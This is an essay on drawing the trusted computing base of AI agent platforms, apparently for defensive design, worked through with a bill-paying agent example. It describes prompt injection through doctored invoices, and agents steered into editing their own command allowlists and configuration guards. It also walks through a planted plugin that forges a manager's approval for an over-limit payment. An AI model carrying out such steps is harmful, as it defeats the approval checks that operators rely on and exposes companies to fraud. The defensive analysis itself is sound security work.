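# The trusted computing base of an AI agent platform: separating fixed infrastructure from state the agent can write

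## What a trusted computing base is and what an agent platform is made of

The trusted computing base of a computer system is all the hardware, software and settings whose failure could break a security rule the system must keep. The rule still holds even if everything outside the base is buggy or hostile. The idea comes from military computing in the 1970s and 1980s, when people with different security clearances began to share one machine. Security researchers now apply the idea to AI agent platforms, which run a language model in a loop and give it tools, files and a memory so it can carry out work as well as answer questions.

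The boundary of the trusted computing base is hard to draw on an agent platform. An agent has to write files to do its job, and the platform reads some of those files back as instructions. Other files, often on the same disk, contain the rules that the agent must not be able to change.

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its bills. The agent reads invoices that suppliers email, keeps notes on each supplier, and runs small programs to check totals. It may pay up to $500 on its own, but a person has to approve any larger payment. The company wants two things to hold whatever the agent does: no payment above $500 goes out without approval, and every payment appears in the log. Precise statements like these are *security claims*. Neither claim is violated if the agent misreads an invoice or fills its notes with nonsense. Splitting a $900 bill into two $450 payments wouldn't violate the first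 claim either, so claims need careful wording.

### The base and the reference monitor

The *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (US Department of Defense, 1985), which security engineers call the Orange Book, gives the standard definition of a trusted computing base. The base is "the totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", including hardware and firmware, that together enforce a security policy. Whether it enforces the policy correctly depends on those mechanisms and on administrators entering the right parameters, such as a user's clearance. The payment agent's $500 limit is such a parameter. A flawless payment check will still enforce the wrong limit if the file it reads the limit from is wrong, so the base has to include settings as well as code.

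The Orange Book mainly addresses operating systems, but it allows for policies about objects that are meaningful only within an application, for example in embedded systems. A payment policy is of this kind, because an operating system handles network traffic but does not represent invoices or dollar limits. The trusted computing base then includes the application code that enforces the policy and the parts of the operating system which that code relies on.

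"Trusted" here means relied upon, not shown to be reliable, so a trusted component can still have many security flaws.

At the centre of a well-built base sits a component older than the Orange Book. In a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. The threat he had in view was a user with a legitimate account who could run any program he liked and would use it to seize the machine. The list can take the form of a matrix, with a row for each actor, a column for each resource and the permitted operations in the cells. In the payment agent's row, the cell for supplier notes would hold "read, write" and the cell for the limit file "read" at most. An outside authority fills in the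 cells. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

1. It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the check, the check is worthless.
2. The system must always invoke it. If some programs run without the check, those programs count as part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
3. It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness somebody can assure. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

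Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory, which made it a reference monitor of a sort. But to read or write a device, the program had to call the operating system's supervisor, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check suspended. Even if the supervisor itself counted as the check, it was too large, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions including its supporting software. It was also open to tampering, since people trying to break into GCOS III had already succeeded several times. GCOS III was trusted because the secrets on those machines depended on it, even though it was not trustworthy.

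The best-known argument for a small base comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They pointed out that a flaw that grants too much access does not show up in normal use, because ordinary users seldom try forbidden things. If a bug in the payment agent's invoice reader produces wrong totals, someone complains within days, but a bug that lets one odd kind of large payment skip approval may go unnoticed for years. Finding it takes line-by-line inspection, which is practical only for small, simple code. Small size only makes errors easier to find, so a twenty-line payment check can still be wrong.

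The Department of Defense also concluded that when developers add security to a system later, the trusted computing base tends to spread over most of the system. Testing is then the only evidence of security, and the base is too complex to test exhaustively.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles, more as warnings than as absolute rules. The first is to keep the mechanism small. The right-hand column shows how each principle applies to the payment agent.

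| Principle | What it asks | For the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Keep the design small and simple | One short program compares amounts with the limit and does nothing else |
| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse unless a rule permits | If the check cannot read the limit, no payment leaves |
| Complete mediation | Check every access to every object | Retries and scheduled payments go through the same check |
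| Open design | Do not depend on a secret mechanism | The agent may read the check's source code; only the keys stay secret |
| Separation of privilege | Require two keys where feasible | A large payment needs the agent's request and a person's approval |
| Least privilege | Give each program only what its job needs | The invoice reader holds no bank credentials |
| Least common mechanism | Share little machinery between users | Two departments' agents keep separate note stores |
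| Psychological acceptability | Make correct use easy | The approver sees a payee and an amount, not a page of raw data |

### One request through an agent platform

The program that runs an agent's loop is the *harness*. It builds the prompt, calls the model and carries out the model's tool calls. The platform also includes the tools, storage, credentials, logs and a network gateway. One example is OpenClaw, an open-source platform that people install on their own machines. It appeared in November 2025 and had more than 360,000 GitHub stars by May 2026, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026). The paper derives a common architecture for OpenClaw and similar platforms. A $340 invoice would pass through that architecture as follows.

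The email arrives at the gateway, which checks whether this sender or channel is allowed to talk to the agent. Timers can also produce events, so an agent may start work without anyone writing to it.

Next, the harness gathers material for the prompt. Pirch and colleagues write the system prompt as *f*(*I*, *M*, *T*, *S*, *C*), where *I* is the agent's identity files, *M* is the memory entries relevant to this event, *T* is the descriptions of its tools, *S* is the descriptions of its skills, and *C* is the saved context of the session. A *skill* is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a kind of task, such as matching an invoice to a purchase order. The event becomes the user prompt.

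The harness puts both prompts into a message list and sends the list to the model, which returns text. Suppose the text contains a tool call to look up a supplier in the notes. The harness parses the call, runs the tool, appends the result to the list and sends the longer list back. On the next round, the model may return a call to the payment tool, with a payee and an amount. The loop stops when the model signals that it has finished or the number of rounds reaches a maximum, and a reply goes out through the gateway.

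The model never accesses the bank directly. It emits text and the harness acts on it, so the tool call is a natural place for a check. Tools that run code are a large exception, because a single call starts a program that can do whatever its permissions allow, with no further call for the harness to inspect.

*Agent loop*, part of OpenClaw's documentation, describes how the harness validates a tool's arguments against the tool's declared format before running it. It also describes how *plugins* can intercept and block tool calls. Plugins are third-party code that operators can install, and they run inside the harness process with the harness's privileges. A plugin that blocks tool calls looks somewhat like a reference monitor, but it shares a process with a lot of other code.

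The run also leaves stored state behind. Pirch and colleagues classify identity files, skills, credentials and permissions as persistent, and the task queue, session history, tool outputs and log files as ephemeral, meaning the platform could delete them when the loop ends. This classification doesn't suit the payment agent, because its second security claim makes the payment log the most important record. The Orange Book already required systems to protect audit data from modification and destruction.

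OpenClaw keeps most of the text that shapes the agent in one folder, the workspace. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists `AGENTS.md` for operating instructions, `SOUL.md` for persona and boundaries, `IDENTITY.md` for the agent's name and manner, `USER.md` for the user's preferences, `MEMORY.md` for long-term facts, a dated log for each day, and a folder of skills, among other files. The workspace is also the working directory for the agent's file tools, so an ordinary file-writing call can change the agent's memory, identity files and skills. A skill in the workspace overrides one of the same name that shipped with the platform. Users want agents to be able to make these changes. The Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes a research group's agents that install the tools they need, fix bugs they run into and write down what they learn.

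Configuration and credentials are stored outside the workspace, but only their location separates them from it. According to OpenClaw, the workspace is a default directory and not a hard sandbox, so a tool that uses an absolute path can reach other parts of the host unless the operator turns on sandboxing. Pirch and colleagues attacked OpenClaw running with mostly default settings and overwrote both the agent's source code and its configuration.

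Text in the identity files guides the model but doesn't enforce anything. If the company writes "never pay more than $500" into `AGENTS.md`, the model will probably comply, but later text in the same prompt can still lead it to exceed the limit.

### How an agent differs from an ordinary program

A conventional bill-paying program has fixed code, so a reviewer can read it and list every circumstance in which it pays. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) observes that an agent has no fixed program to analyse, since it in effect composes a new one for each task. In the paper's example, a user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in a software project, and the agent needs write access to one comment box and nothing else. The user then asks for a summary of the issue, which changes the right set of permissions, so no developer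 could have written the policy in advance.

Outsiders' text can also steer the agent. An accounting program treats an invoice as data, but a language model receives it in the same message list as its instructions and cannot reliably tell the two apart. A line in the small print saying that the supplier's bank details have changed may be enough to steer the agent. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*, and Christodorescu and colleagues compare the underlying mechanism to a program that loads new code while it runs. Web browsers also do this, but a browser can tell which site a script came from, confine it, and verify that it has not changed since the site's developer approved it. Agents mostly lack equivalent protections. A platform cannot simply ban outside instructions, because a tool's documentation is also outside text, and the agent has to follow it to use the tool.

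An agent platform also includes files that the agent can write. Ordinary programs save state, but they rarely save their own instructions. In Hermes, another agent platform, the agent maintains its own memory file. Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* explains that a new entry goes to disk at once, while the prompt keeps the snapshot of the file that the platform took when the session began. A false note about a supplier can therefore do no harm in the session in which the agent writes it and then mislead the agent in the next one, which makes stored memory attractive to attackers.

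Pirch and colleagues think this problem is less new than it seems. In their analogy, the model is an untrusted user, the harness is the kernel and tools are system calls, and operating systems have had to protect themselves from untrusted users for decades. Anderson's malicious user also chose his actions at run time. For the $500 claim they seem right, because a check compares the amount with a limit regardless of who or what chose it. The analogy helps less with a claim such as "pay only genuine invoices", because applying that rule takes judgement. It also describes a design that many platforms do not yet have. A kernel sits below user programs, behind hardware protection, while in many OpenClaw-style agents the model's output, tool execution, memory management and file access share one trust domain.

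If the harness enforces nothing, the model becomes part of the trusted computing base. Christodorescu and colleagues find this in many agent systems and doubt that anyone can build provable defences on top of such a model. They imagine a monitor that refuses 99% of forbidden requests. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 100 doctored invoices has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one through.

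### Hashes, measurement and remote attestation

A cryptographic *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number. The same file always gives the same number, changing even one character gives a different one, and nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If someone edits the payment limit from 500 to 5000, the hash of the settings file changes. The hash doesn't show which version was approved, so the company has to keep the approved version's hash somewhere the agent cannot write.

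A *measurement* is a hash of a component, taken before the component runs. A malicious program that is already running could report a false hash of itself, so each stage measures the next one before handing over control. For example, the firmware measures the operating system, and the operating system measures the harness. Nothing measures the first component in the chain, usually a piece of hardware, and every later measurement relies on it. Measurement works best on *immutable* parts, which neither the agent nor anything it can start can change, and which people replace only through a release procedure outside the agent's reach. The agent's notes change several times a day, so there is no fixed hash to compare them against.

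*Remote attestation* sends measurements to someone who does not run the machine. The hardware signs a report of what it measured, and a *verifier* checks the signature and compares each measurement with a *reference value*, the measurement expected for an approved component. The company's auditor could use this to confirm that the approved payment check was running, not a lookalike. Unmitigated Risk's *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* treats such proof as necessary alongside a small base, since an attacker who swaps in a lookalike gains all the original's access. According to the essay, the cloud operator physically possesses the hardware of rented servers, so attestation there supports narrow claims about which software ran but does not stop a determined operator. A report made at startup also does not cover later changes, and an approved component's measurement matches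 its reference value even if the component has a bug.

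## Deciding which components belong in the trusted base

What belongs in a platform's trusted computing base depends on the particular security claim. The payment limit and the secrecy of supplier data may depend on quite different parts of the same machine. CS 161, a computer security course at Berkeley, teaches that the base must be large enough that nothing outside it can defeat the security goals. Anything beyond that minimum is extra code that somebody has to inspect.

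To find the trusted base, the designer states the claim and the adversary, lists every component, identifies which components the claim depends on and which ones the agent can write, and then removes any overlap between those two sets.

### The claim, the adversary and the components

Two claims must hold for the payment agent. The approval claim is that no payment above $500 is made without approval, and the logging claim is that every payment appears in the log. Each claim needs a stated adversary, because a design that stops one adversary may not stop another.

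The weakest adversary is the agent itself, which can do whatever its tools allow, whether it is steered by a doctored invoice or misbehaves on its own. A malicious skill can do more because it may include its own code. Pirch and colleagues point out that skills in the AgentSkill format can bundle programs, which enter the system when someone installs the skill. The harm depends on which account runs those programs, regardless of the model's output.

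A hostile cloud operator is a much stronger attacker than the one Pirch and colleagues assume, who has no direct access to the host. The choice of attacker leads the two papers to different trusted bases. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) assumes an adversary who controls the host operating system, the storage, the network and the hypervisor, which is the program that runs the virtual machines. This adversary can read or change unprotected memory and forge messages. Such an operator could change the payment limit on disk or in the memory of the program that checks it, and file permissions would not prevent this. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) makes the general point that anyone with enough privilege below the software can bypass software-only defences. The remedy is hardware protection, such as a confidential virtual machine,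 whose memory the processor protects from the host. This removes the operator from the trusted base and adds the processor's protection features. Bodea and colleagues still do not try to stop physical attacks, side channels or denial of service.

Suppose the company trusts its cloud provider, so that its adversaries are the agent and malicious skills.

People listing the components of a trusted base tend to leave out those they don't associate with security. IBM's *Protection of the Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* calls for administrators of the AIX operating system to protect not just programs but also the data that trusted programs use in security decisions, the files that run at startup, and special files that give access to the base, such as the one that exposes the kernel's memory.

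*Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for agents that extend themselves, has an unusually full list of trusted components. It includes the Python interpreter, the storage backend, the host operating system, and the human operator whenever that person accepts an approval. Turning on the graphical interface adds the whole desktop application to the trusted base, including the supply chain of its libraries, because the interface can reach the operator's controls. A company that adds an approval window to its payment agent may enlarge the base in the same way.

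### The dependency rule

The classical definition becomes a test that a designer can apply on paper. Begin with the enforcers of the claim, meaning the components that refuse a forbidden action. Write *x* → *y* when component *x* uses code, settings or keys from component *y*. Then *D*, the set of components the claim depends on, is the smallest set for which:

- every enforcer is in *D*;
- if *x* is in *D* and *x* → *y*, then *y* is in *D*.

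*W*, the set of components the agent can write, is the smallest set for which:

- everything that the agent's tools can write is in *W*, and so is everything that a program started by the agent can write;
- if a running program loads code from *W*, then that program and everything it can write are in *W*.

The partition is sound for the claim only if no component is in both sets (*D* ∩ *W* = ∅). If the sets don't overlap, the agent cannot alter the enforcement, though a bug in a component of *D* could still make it incorrect.

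Both definitions include indirect dependencies, because the part the agent can change is often several steps away from the check. Suppose the payment check reads its limit from a protected file, a startup script writes that file from a template, and the template is in the agent's workspace. The check and the limit file both look safe, but the agent can edit the template to change the limit at the next startup. In *AGATE* (2026), a design for blocking harmful sequences of tool calls, the trusted base contains the decision code and the host components that code relies on, such as the hook that intercepts tool calls and the path that delivers genuine approvals. The paper notes that leaving the rest of the harness out of the base "does not remove these dependencies".

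*W* is easier to work out when the platform states it. In *L3M* (2026), a harness for agents that extend themselves, the agent's write roots are its workspace, a directory for its persona, and every repository it has claimed, each on the agent's own branch. Claiming another repository adds to the set, and the file tools confine every path to these roots. A neighbouring directory belongs to the harness and holds, among other things, the grants that define what the agent may do. A person can change a grant by editing a file there, but the agent can't read or write anything in that directory. The payment agent also runs code, so a path check in the file tools would not be enough. Any program it starts needs the same limits.

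*W* also changes over time. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes coding agents that install packages and browser agents that add extensions. After an installation, the agent can do anything the package can do, so the approved configuration no longer describes the running agent, and a partition worked out beforehand may be wrong.

Some contact between the two sets is unavoidable. The payment check, for example, has to read a request that the agent wrote. A checking program makes this safe by accepting only input in a narrow form, such as a payee from the supplier list and a positive amount, and applying the limit to it. Since no request that gets through can break the claim, the claim no longer depends on what the agent writes. It depends instead on the checking program, which therefore belongs in *D*.

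A weak checking program can leave the trusted base open to changes by the agent, as OpenClaw's developers found in the spring of 2026. OpenClaw gives the agent a tool for changing the platform's configuration, and a guard was supposed to keep the tool away from security settings. According to OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, the guard relied on a hand-kept list of forbidden settings, which fell behind as the configuration format grew. A steered model with access to the tool could then change settings for running commands, forwarding credentials and the operator's own policies, and the changes survived a restart. The developers replaced the list with a short list of settings the agent may change, and the guard now refuses all others. If they forget to add a setting to the new list, the agent may be unable to use a feature, but the omission doesn't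 expose the trusted base.

When *D* and *W* overlap and no checking program will do, the designer has to remove either the agent's write access to the overlap or the enforcer's dependence on it. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a straightforward example in Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent. An injected prompt could make the agent edit its own `settings.json`, which listed the commands it could run without asking. The attacker added a command to the list, and the agent ran it on the developer's machine. Christodorescu and colleagues recommend making such files immutable to the agent and requiring a person to approve changes, which takes the files out of *W*.

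In *Analyzing Integrity Protection in the SELinux Example Policy*, Jaeger, Sailer and Zhang (2003) applied a similar procedure to the access rules of SELinux, a security-hardened version of Linux, whose policy had more than 50,000 statements. They proposed a base, used a tool to find every place where it took input from outside, and resolved the conflicts partly by allowing such input through programs that check it. Their proposed minimal base had 30 types of process, and they still had to list the work needed to protect it. An agent platform has far fewer rules, but they may not all be written down in one policy, as SELinux's were.

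### Fourteen components of the payment agent

Suppose the company's design includes a *payment gateway*, separate from the harness, that receives each payment request. The gateway compares the amount with the limit in a policy file, reads the bank key from a credential store, makes the payment, and writes a log entry. If the amount is above the limit, the harness sends the request to a manager over an approval channel and passes the answer to the gateway. The gateway and the harness start from the same container image, a package of program files and libraries, but run under separate accounts.

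The agent can write to its workspace, its memory file and its skill directory, and it can add future tasks to a scheduler table. The code it runs has the same permissions.

The payment gateway enforces the approval claim. It uses the policy file, the credential store, the approval channel and its own program files in the container image. It also acts on the harness's report of a manager's approval, so the harness is in *D* too. The harness uses the tool list to look up which program to start for each tool name.

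| Component | Role in the design | In *D* as drawn | In *W* as drawn | In *D* after both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment gateway | Checks the amount and pays | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy file | Holds the $500 limit | Yes | No | Yes |
| Credential store | Releases the bank key to the payment gateway only | Yes | No | Yes |
| Approval channel | Carries the manager's answer | Yes | No | Yes |
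| Container image | Supplies the program files | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harness | Runs the agent loop and relays approvals | Yes | No | No |
| Tool list | Maps tool names to programs | Yes | No | No |
| Log | Records payments | No | No | No |
| Model weights | Determine how the model responds | No | No | No |
| System prompt | Holds the company's fixed instructions | No | No | No |
| Scheduler table | Holds times and messages for later tasks | No | Yes | No |
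| Memory file | Holds notes on suppliers | No | Yes | No |
| Skill directory | Holds instructions for kinds of task | No | Yes | No |
| Workspace | Holds invoices and working files | No | Yes | No |

The credential store is in *D* because it makes the payment gateway the only way to pay. If the bank key were also in an environment variable that the agent's code could read, the agent could bypass the limit by calling the bank directly. The guarantees in *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, similarly require its three adapters to be the only paths by which agents reach models, tools and storage. According to the paper, this is hard to ensure in real companies, where agents may already have credentials or direct access to files.

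The tool list needs care because what a tool runs can change while its name stays the same. Pirch and colleagues describe how a malicious skill can make this change, for example by overwriting a helper script or by altering the search path, the list of folders in which the system looks for programs. If the harness searched the workspace first, the agent could supply its own version of any tool, and the tool list would in effect be in *W*.

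The scheduler table stays out of *D* only because each row is limited to a time and a message, and the harness delivers the message to the model like any other text. If a row could also hold a command for the harness to run, the agent would be writing code for a component in *D*.

For the logging claim, *D* also includes the log. The agent's actions trigger log entries, but the payment gateway composes them from fields it has checked, and the agent cannot edit or delete them. Strictly applied, the rule also keeps the policy file in the base for this claim, because the rule counts whole components and the payment gateway uses that file, even though the $500 limit doesn't affect how log entries are written. The resulting set is safe but larger than necessary, and the company could shrink it by splitting the payment gateway into two programs.

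All fourteen components also depend on an operating system kernel, a container runtime and a processor, which belong in *D* for every claim. The agent must not be able to write to those either.

### The plugin folder

According to the table, the design is sound. Seven components are in *D*, four are in *W*, and none is in both. The harness reads all four of the agent's stores, but the designer has checked that it treats their contents as text to pass to the model.

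This is true of the scheduler table, the memory file and the workspace. It is only partly true of the skill directory, because the harness also searches that directory for plugins when it starts and loads any it finds into its own process. It does this so that a skill can come with its own tool.

The attack begins on Monday, when a doctored invoice leads the agent to save a "supplier matching" skill that contains a small plugin file. Overnight, the harness restarts and loads the plugin. On Tuesday, another invoice leads the agent to request $9,000, and the plugin reports that a manager has approved the payment, although no manager was asked. The payment gateway receives a request above the limit with an approval attached, and pays it. The limit in the policy file is still $500, and the container image still has the hash the company approved.

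Applying the dependency rule would have revealed this. The harness uses code from the skill directory, so the skill directory belongs in *D* as well as *W*. Because the harness runs code the agent wrote, the harness and everything its account can write also belong in *W*. In this design, that includes the tool list and the messages on the approval channel. The actual overlap between *D* and *W* therefore has four members: the skill directory, the harness, the tool list and the approval channel.

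OpenClaw had a flaw of this kind until March 2026. GitLab's *CVE-2026-32920* (2026) records that OpenClaw loaded plugins from a folder inside the current workspace even if no one had installed or approved them. The attacker in that report was an outsider who hid a plugin in a shared code repository, and the plugin ran as soon as a user started OpenClaw from a copy of the repository. An agent that can write to its workspace could also put a file in that folder. GitLab's *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026), an advisory from the same month, states that OpenClaw treats plugins as trusted code.

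The simplest repair is to load plugins only from the container image and to read the skill directory only as text. A person reviews each plugin before it goes into an image. The agent can still write skills, and scripts inside them still run, but under the restricted account that runs the agent's other code. OpenClaw's developers instead now require a workspace plugin to be explicitly marked as trusted before it loads, according to GCVE's *GHSA-99QW-6MR3-36QR* (2026). This works as long as the agent cannot write the mark, which is now part of *D*.

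Text-only skills also need some caution. OpenClaw can refresh its list of skills mid-session, so an edited skill may take effect on the agent's next turn. Its documentation advises operators to treat skill folders as trusted code and restrict who can modify them. The default layout fits poorly with this advice because it puts a skills folder in the agent's own working directory. A bad text skill does not undermine the approval claim, because it can only steer the model, and the claim does not depend on the model.

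After the plugin repair, the overlap is empty again, but *D* still contains the whole harness, which is large and changes often. A further repair removes the harness from *D* by having the payment gateway itself send the payee and the amount to the manager's screen. The manager's answer goes straight back to the gateway with a signature that covers both the payee and the amount. Approval no longer depends on the harness, so the harness and its tool list are removed from *D*, leaving five of the fourteen components. If somebody later reintroduces the plugin flaw, the approval claim still holds, provided that the harness's account cannot write to any of those five components or forge the manager's signature.

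This repair also limits how far a steered agent can mislead the manager, because the payee and amount on the screen no longer pass through anything the agent controls. The manager remains in the trusted base, as the human operator does in *Agent libOS*, and can still approve a fraudulent bill by mistake.

Moving work from one program to another does not always shrink the trusted base. Pirch and colleagues make this point about Nanobot, an agent platform whose core loop has fewer than 6,000 lines because most functions live in separate tools. The split improves security only if the parts outside the core have less privilege and the core checks their requests. Otherwise, they write, the system "merely relocates complexity without reducing authority". If the company had put approvals into a separate helper program that ran under the harness's account, the Tuesday payment would still have gone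 out.

### Immutable components that nobody should trust

Whether the agent can change a component and whether a claim depends on it are separate questions. The company can store the model weights on a read-only disk and check their hash every morning, leaving the agent no way to alter them. The weights can still produce a request for $9,000 when the input includes a doctored invoice. They are immutable but untrusted, which is fine for the approval claim because they are in neither *D* nor *W*. By contrast, Amp relied on a settings file that the agent could edit.

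Writers on agent security often treat the two properties as one. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, defines the base as the components whose compromise undermines security, and lists the model weights and the system prompt first. The same passage calls the model an "untrusted code generator" whose output must be validated before it runs. These statements are consistent if the first is about an attacker replacing the weights and the second is about what intact weights may produce. But if validation stops every harmful output, replacing the weights cannot break the security claim either, so the weights do not belong in the base for that claim.

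The company still has good reasons to keep the weights fixed. Its tests of how well the agent reads invoices apply only to the weights it tested, and a replacement model might make many more mistakes or leak data through channels that no claim covers.

### Whether the model belongs in the base

Christodorescu and colleagues describe a trusted base as probabilistic if it includes the model. They compare it with the no-execute bit, a processor feature that marks a region of memory as data so that the processor will never run it as code. Defences against memory attacks rely on the bit working every time, and hardly anyone would build such a defence if the bit only usually worked.

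A small failure rate is one of their three reasons. The second is that nobody can prove a language model will always enforce a rule, as engineers can sometimes prove for a small program. The third is that an attacker can run a search for inputs that look harmless but produce a violation, because a model works on continuous numerical representations of text. Failures are therefore not spread randomly over all invoices, and an attacker who searches well may need far fewer attempts than the average failure rate suggests.

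That description fits one version of the payment agent exactly. Suppose the company has no payment gateway and just writes "never pay more than $500" in the system prompt. The model is then the enforcer. It uses the weights and the system prompt, and since it cannot reliably separate instructions from data, it also uses whatever else is in its context: the memory file, the skills, the workspace files it has opened and the text of each invoice. Most of that is in *W*, so *D* and *W* overlap even if the model rarely makes a mistake. Removing the randomness would not help, because a model that always gave the same answer to the same prompt would still take instructions from its own notes.

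Pirch and colleagues assume the opposite. In their operating-system analogy, the model is an untrusted user who may fall for a phishing email and install something malicious. Skills correspond to the programs that user runs, the model's context to memory, files to disk storage, and timed tasks to the scheduler. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* similarly advises operators to decide first who may talk to the agent, then where it may act, and finally to assume that the model can be manipulated.

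In the payment gateway example, the analogy fits the model, since the approval claim holds whatever the model writes. It fits the harness less well. In the company's original design, the harness did have the kernel's role, because the payment gateway relied on its reports of approvals. After the repairs, only the gateway enforces the approval claim, and the harness is another untrusted program making requests. A designer who takes the analogy literally may spend a lot of effort hardening a harness that could have been left out of the trusted base.

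Bodea and colleagues take a position between these two with Omega, a system that runs agents inside a confidential virtual machine. Its trusted base is the hardware that protects the virtual machine and a runtime that enforces isolation and checks agents' external actions. Agents, models and prompts are untrusted until the platform has measured them and added them to the agent's attested identity. After that, Bodea and colleagues assume that a component "behaves according to its attested measurement".

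That assumption is useful for ordinary code, since the measured payment gateway will apply the same comparison to every amount. It is much less useful for a model, because the measurement fixes the weights but the output also depends on the invoice. Omega's design allows for this by running the model and the agents at the lowest of three privilege levels and checking their actions against policies from outside. Measuring the model therefore adds no support for the approval claim, but it matters for a claim such as "only the model we tested reads our invoices", particularly if the cloud operator might substitute another model.

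The trust boundary that Forough and colleagues sketch for a single agent should be read in the same way. It encloses the model, the local memory, the credentials and the checks on tool use in one protected machine. This protects all of them from the cloud operator but doesn't stop the agent from reaching the credentials, so the designer has to add another boundary inside the machine.

Most of the disagreement therefore comes from writers describing different designs and different adversaries. Several newer designs try to settle the question by stipulating what belongs in the base. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proposes a base of five parts, including a parser, a policy engine and an append-only log, and requires developers to build all of them without language models. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) also excludes language models, along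 with every other component whose output is probabilistic, but it concedes that some policies may need a classifier, for instance to decide whether a document is sensitive. In that case, it says, deterministic enforcement applies to the outcome and not to the classifier. But if the claim is "no sensitive document leaves the company" and a classifier decides which documents are sensitive, the claim depends on the classifier, so the dependency rule places the classifier in the base even though the paper excludes it.

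*AgentKernel* explicitly includes two components based on language models in its trusted base: a filter on what the agent reads and a validator of what it does. The paper acknowledges that the base as a whole is large and has not been minimised. It also raises the question of whether the validator could be removed if the deterministic checks around it were strong enough.

The answer depends on how the platform combines the verdicts. Suppose the company adds a second model that reviews each payment. If a payment needs permission from both the payment gateway and the reviewer, the reviewer can only block payments. An attacker who fools the reviewer still needs the gateway's permission, so the approval claim doesn't depend on the reviewer. If instead the reviewer can approve a $700 payment that "looks routine" without asking a manager, its approval alone can break the claim, so the reviewer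 is in *D*, with all the weaknesses that Christodorescu and colleagues describe.

Some claims, such as "pay only genuine invoices", call for judgement, and if a model supplies that judgement, the model is in the trusted base. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest using deterministic information from outside the model. They cite SkillFence, a system that used a person's browsing history and installed apps to correct a voice assistant's mistakes about which service the person meant. The equivalent for the payment agent is to narrow the claim to "pay only invoices that match an open purchase order, and only to the bank account already on file". A short program can check that, provided the agent cannot write the purchase orders or the bank details. The program will reject genuine invoices that have no purchase order, and a person will have to handle those.

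## Making the trusted base unwritable by the agent

After both repairs, the approval claim depends on five of the payment agent's components, including the payment gateway and the policy file. While the system is running, some mechanism has to block any attempt by the agent, or by a program it started, to change these components. The claim then depends on that mechanism too, which makes the mechanism part of the trusted base.

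The table lists the mechanisms from weakest to strongest. Every row except the last applies to an agent that shares one physical machine with the protected components.

| Where the refusal happens | What joins the base | What an escape takes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | The model and everything in its context | One persuasive piece of text | A few extra words per prompt |
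| A check inside the harness | The whole harness process, with its libraries and plugins | Code running in that process, or a tool that gets around the check | Negligible beside a model call |
| Separate accounts and read-only mounts | The operating system kernel and every program with root (administrator) privileges | A flaw in any of these | Almost none |
| Landlock and seccomp | The kernel and the program that installs the rules | A kernel flaw that the agent can still reach | A short check on file access and system calls |
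| A user-space kernel | The user-space kernel and the host functions it uses | Usually a flaw in each | Slower system calls and file access |
| A micro virtual machine | The hypervisor, its emulated devices and the processor | A flaw in one of these | About an eighth of a second to start |
| Separate hardware | The device and its firmware | A flaw in the firmware or in how it handles messages | Another device |

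The ranking assumes a sensible configuration. A virtual machine with write access to a shared policy file protects that file less well than an ordinary file permission would.

### Prompts, harness checks and file permissions

Telling the model never to touch the policy file costs almost nothing and probably prevents some accidents, but the claim cannot rest on it.

A check in the harness can refuse a file-writing tool call that names the policy file, but it cannot stop a five-line Python program from opening the file directly, because the only call that reaches the harness is a request to run Python.

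File permissions cover that program as well. The company runs the agent's code under one account and the payment gateway under another, and makes root the owner of the policy file. The kernel checks the account whenever any program opens a file. Programs with root's privileges can bypass this check, so they all belong in the trusted base, including tools such as `sudo` that let other users run commands as root.

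An operator can also mount a folder read-only, so the kernel refuses every write made through that mount. A program with enough privilege could remount the folder as writable, so the agent must not have that privilege. The mount also doesn't block writes that reach the same disk by other routes. If a backup program can write to the disk from outside the container, the gateway will read whatever that program left there.

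### Verified read-only images

A verified image detects changes no matter how they reached the disk. Linux provides this through dm-verity, which Android phones use to protect their system software.

The builder divides the finished disk image into blocks, typically of 4,096 bytes, and hashes each one. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so 128 hashes fit in a block. The builder then hashes the blocks of hashes, and repeats this until a single *root hash* remains. A 4 GiB image has 1,048,576 data blocks. Their hashes fill 8,192 blocks, the hashes of those 8,192 blocks fill 64 more, and the hashes of those 64 fit in one block, whose hash is the root hash. The tree adds about 32 MiB, or 0.8% of the image size.

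When a program reads a data block from the disk, the kernel hashes the block and compares the result with the entry one level up. It checks that level against the next, and so on to the root. The first read in this example takes four hashes. Later reads usually take one, because the kernel keeps in memory the hash blocks it has already checked. If even one byte has changed, the read fails with an error. To alter the payment gateway's program on disk, an attacker would also have to replace the root hash, which the operator keeps in signed startup settings that the agent cannot write.

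A single hash check at startup would miss any later change, while the hash tree detects a change the next time the altered data is read from disk. Neither method protects a program already in memory.

A container runtime usually lays a writable layer over the image, and a file in that layer hides the file at the same path below. If the agent can write to that layer over the gateway's program, the gateway may also start from the agent's version while every block of the verified image still matches its hash. The gateway therefore has to run without a writable layer over its program files.

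### Kernel rules for files and system calls

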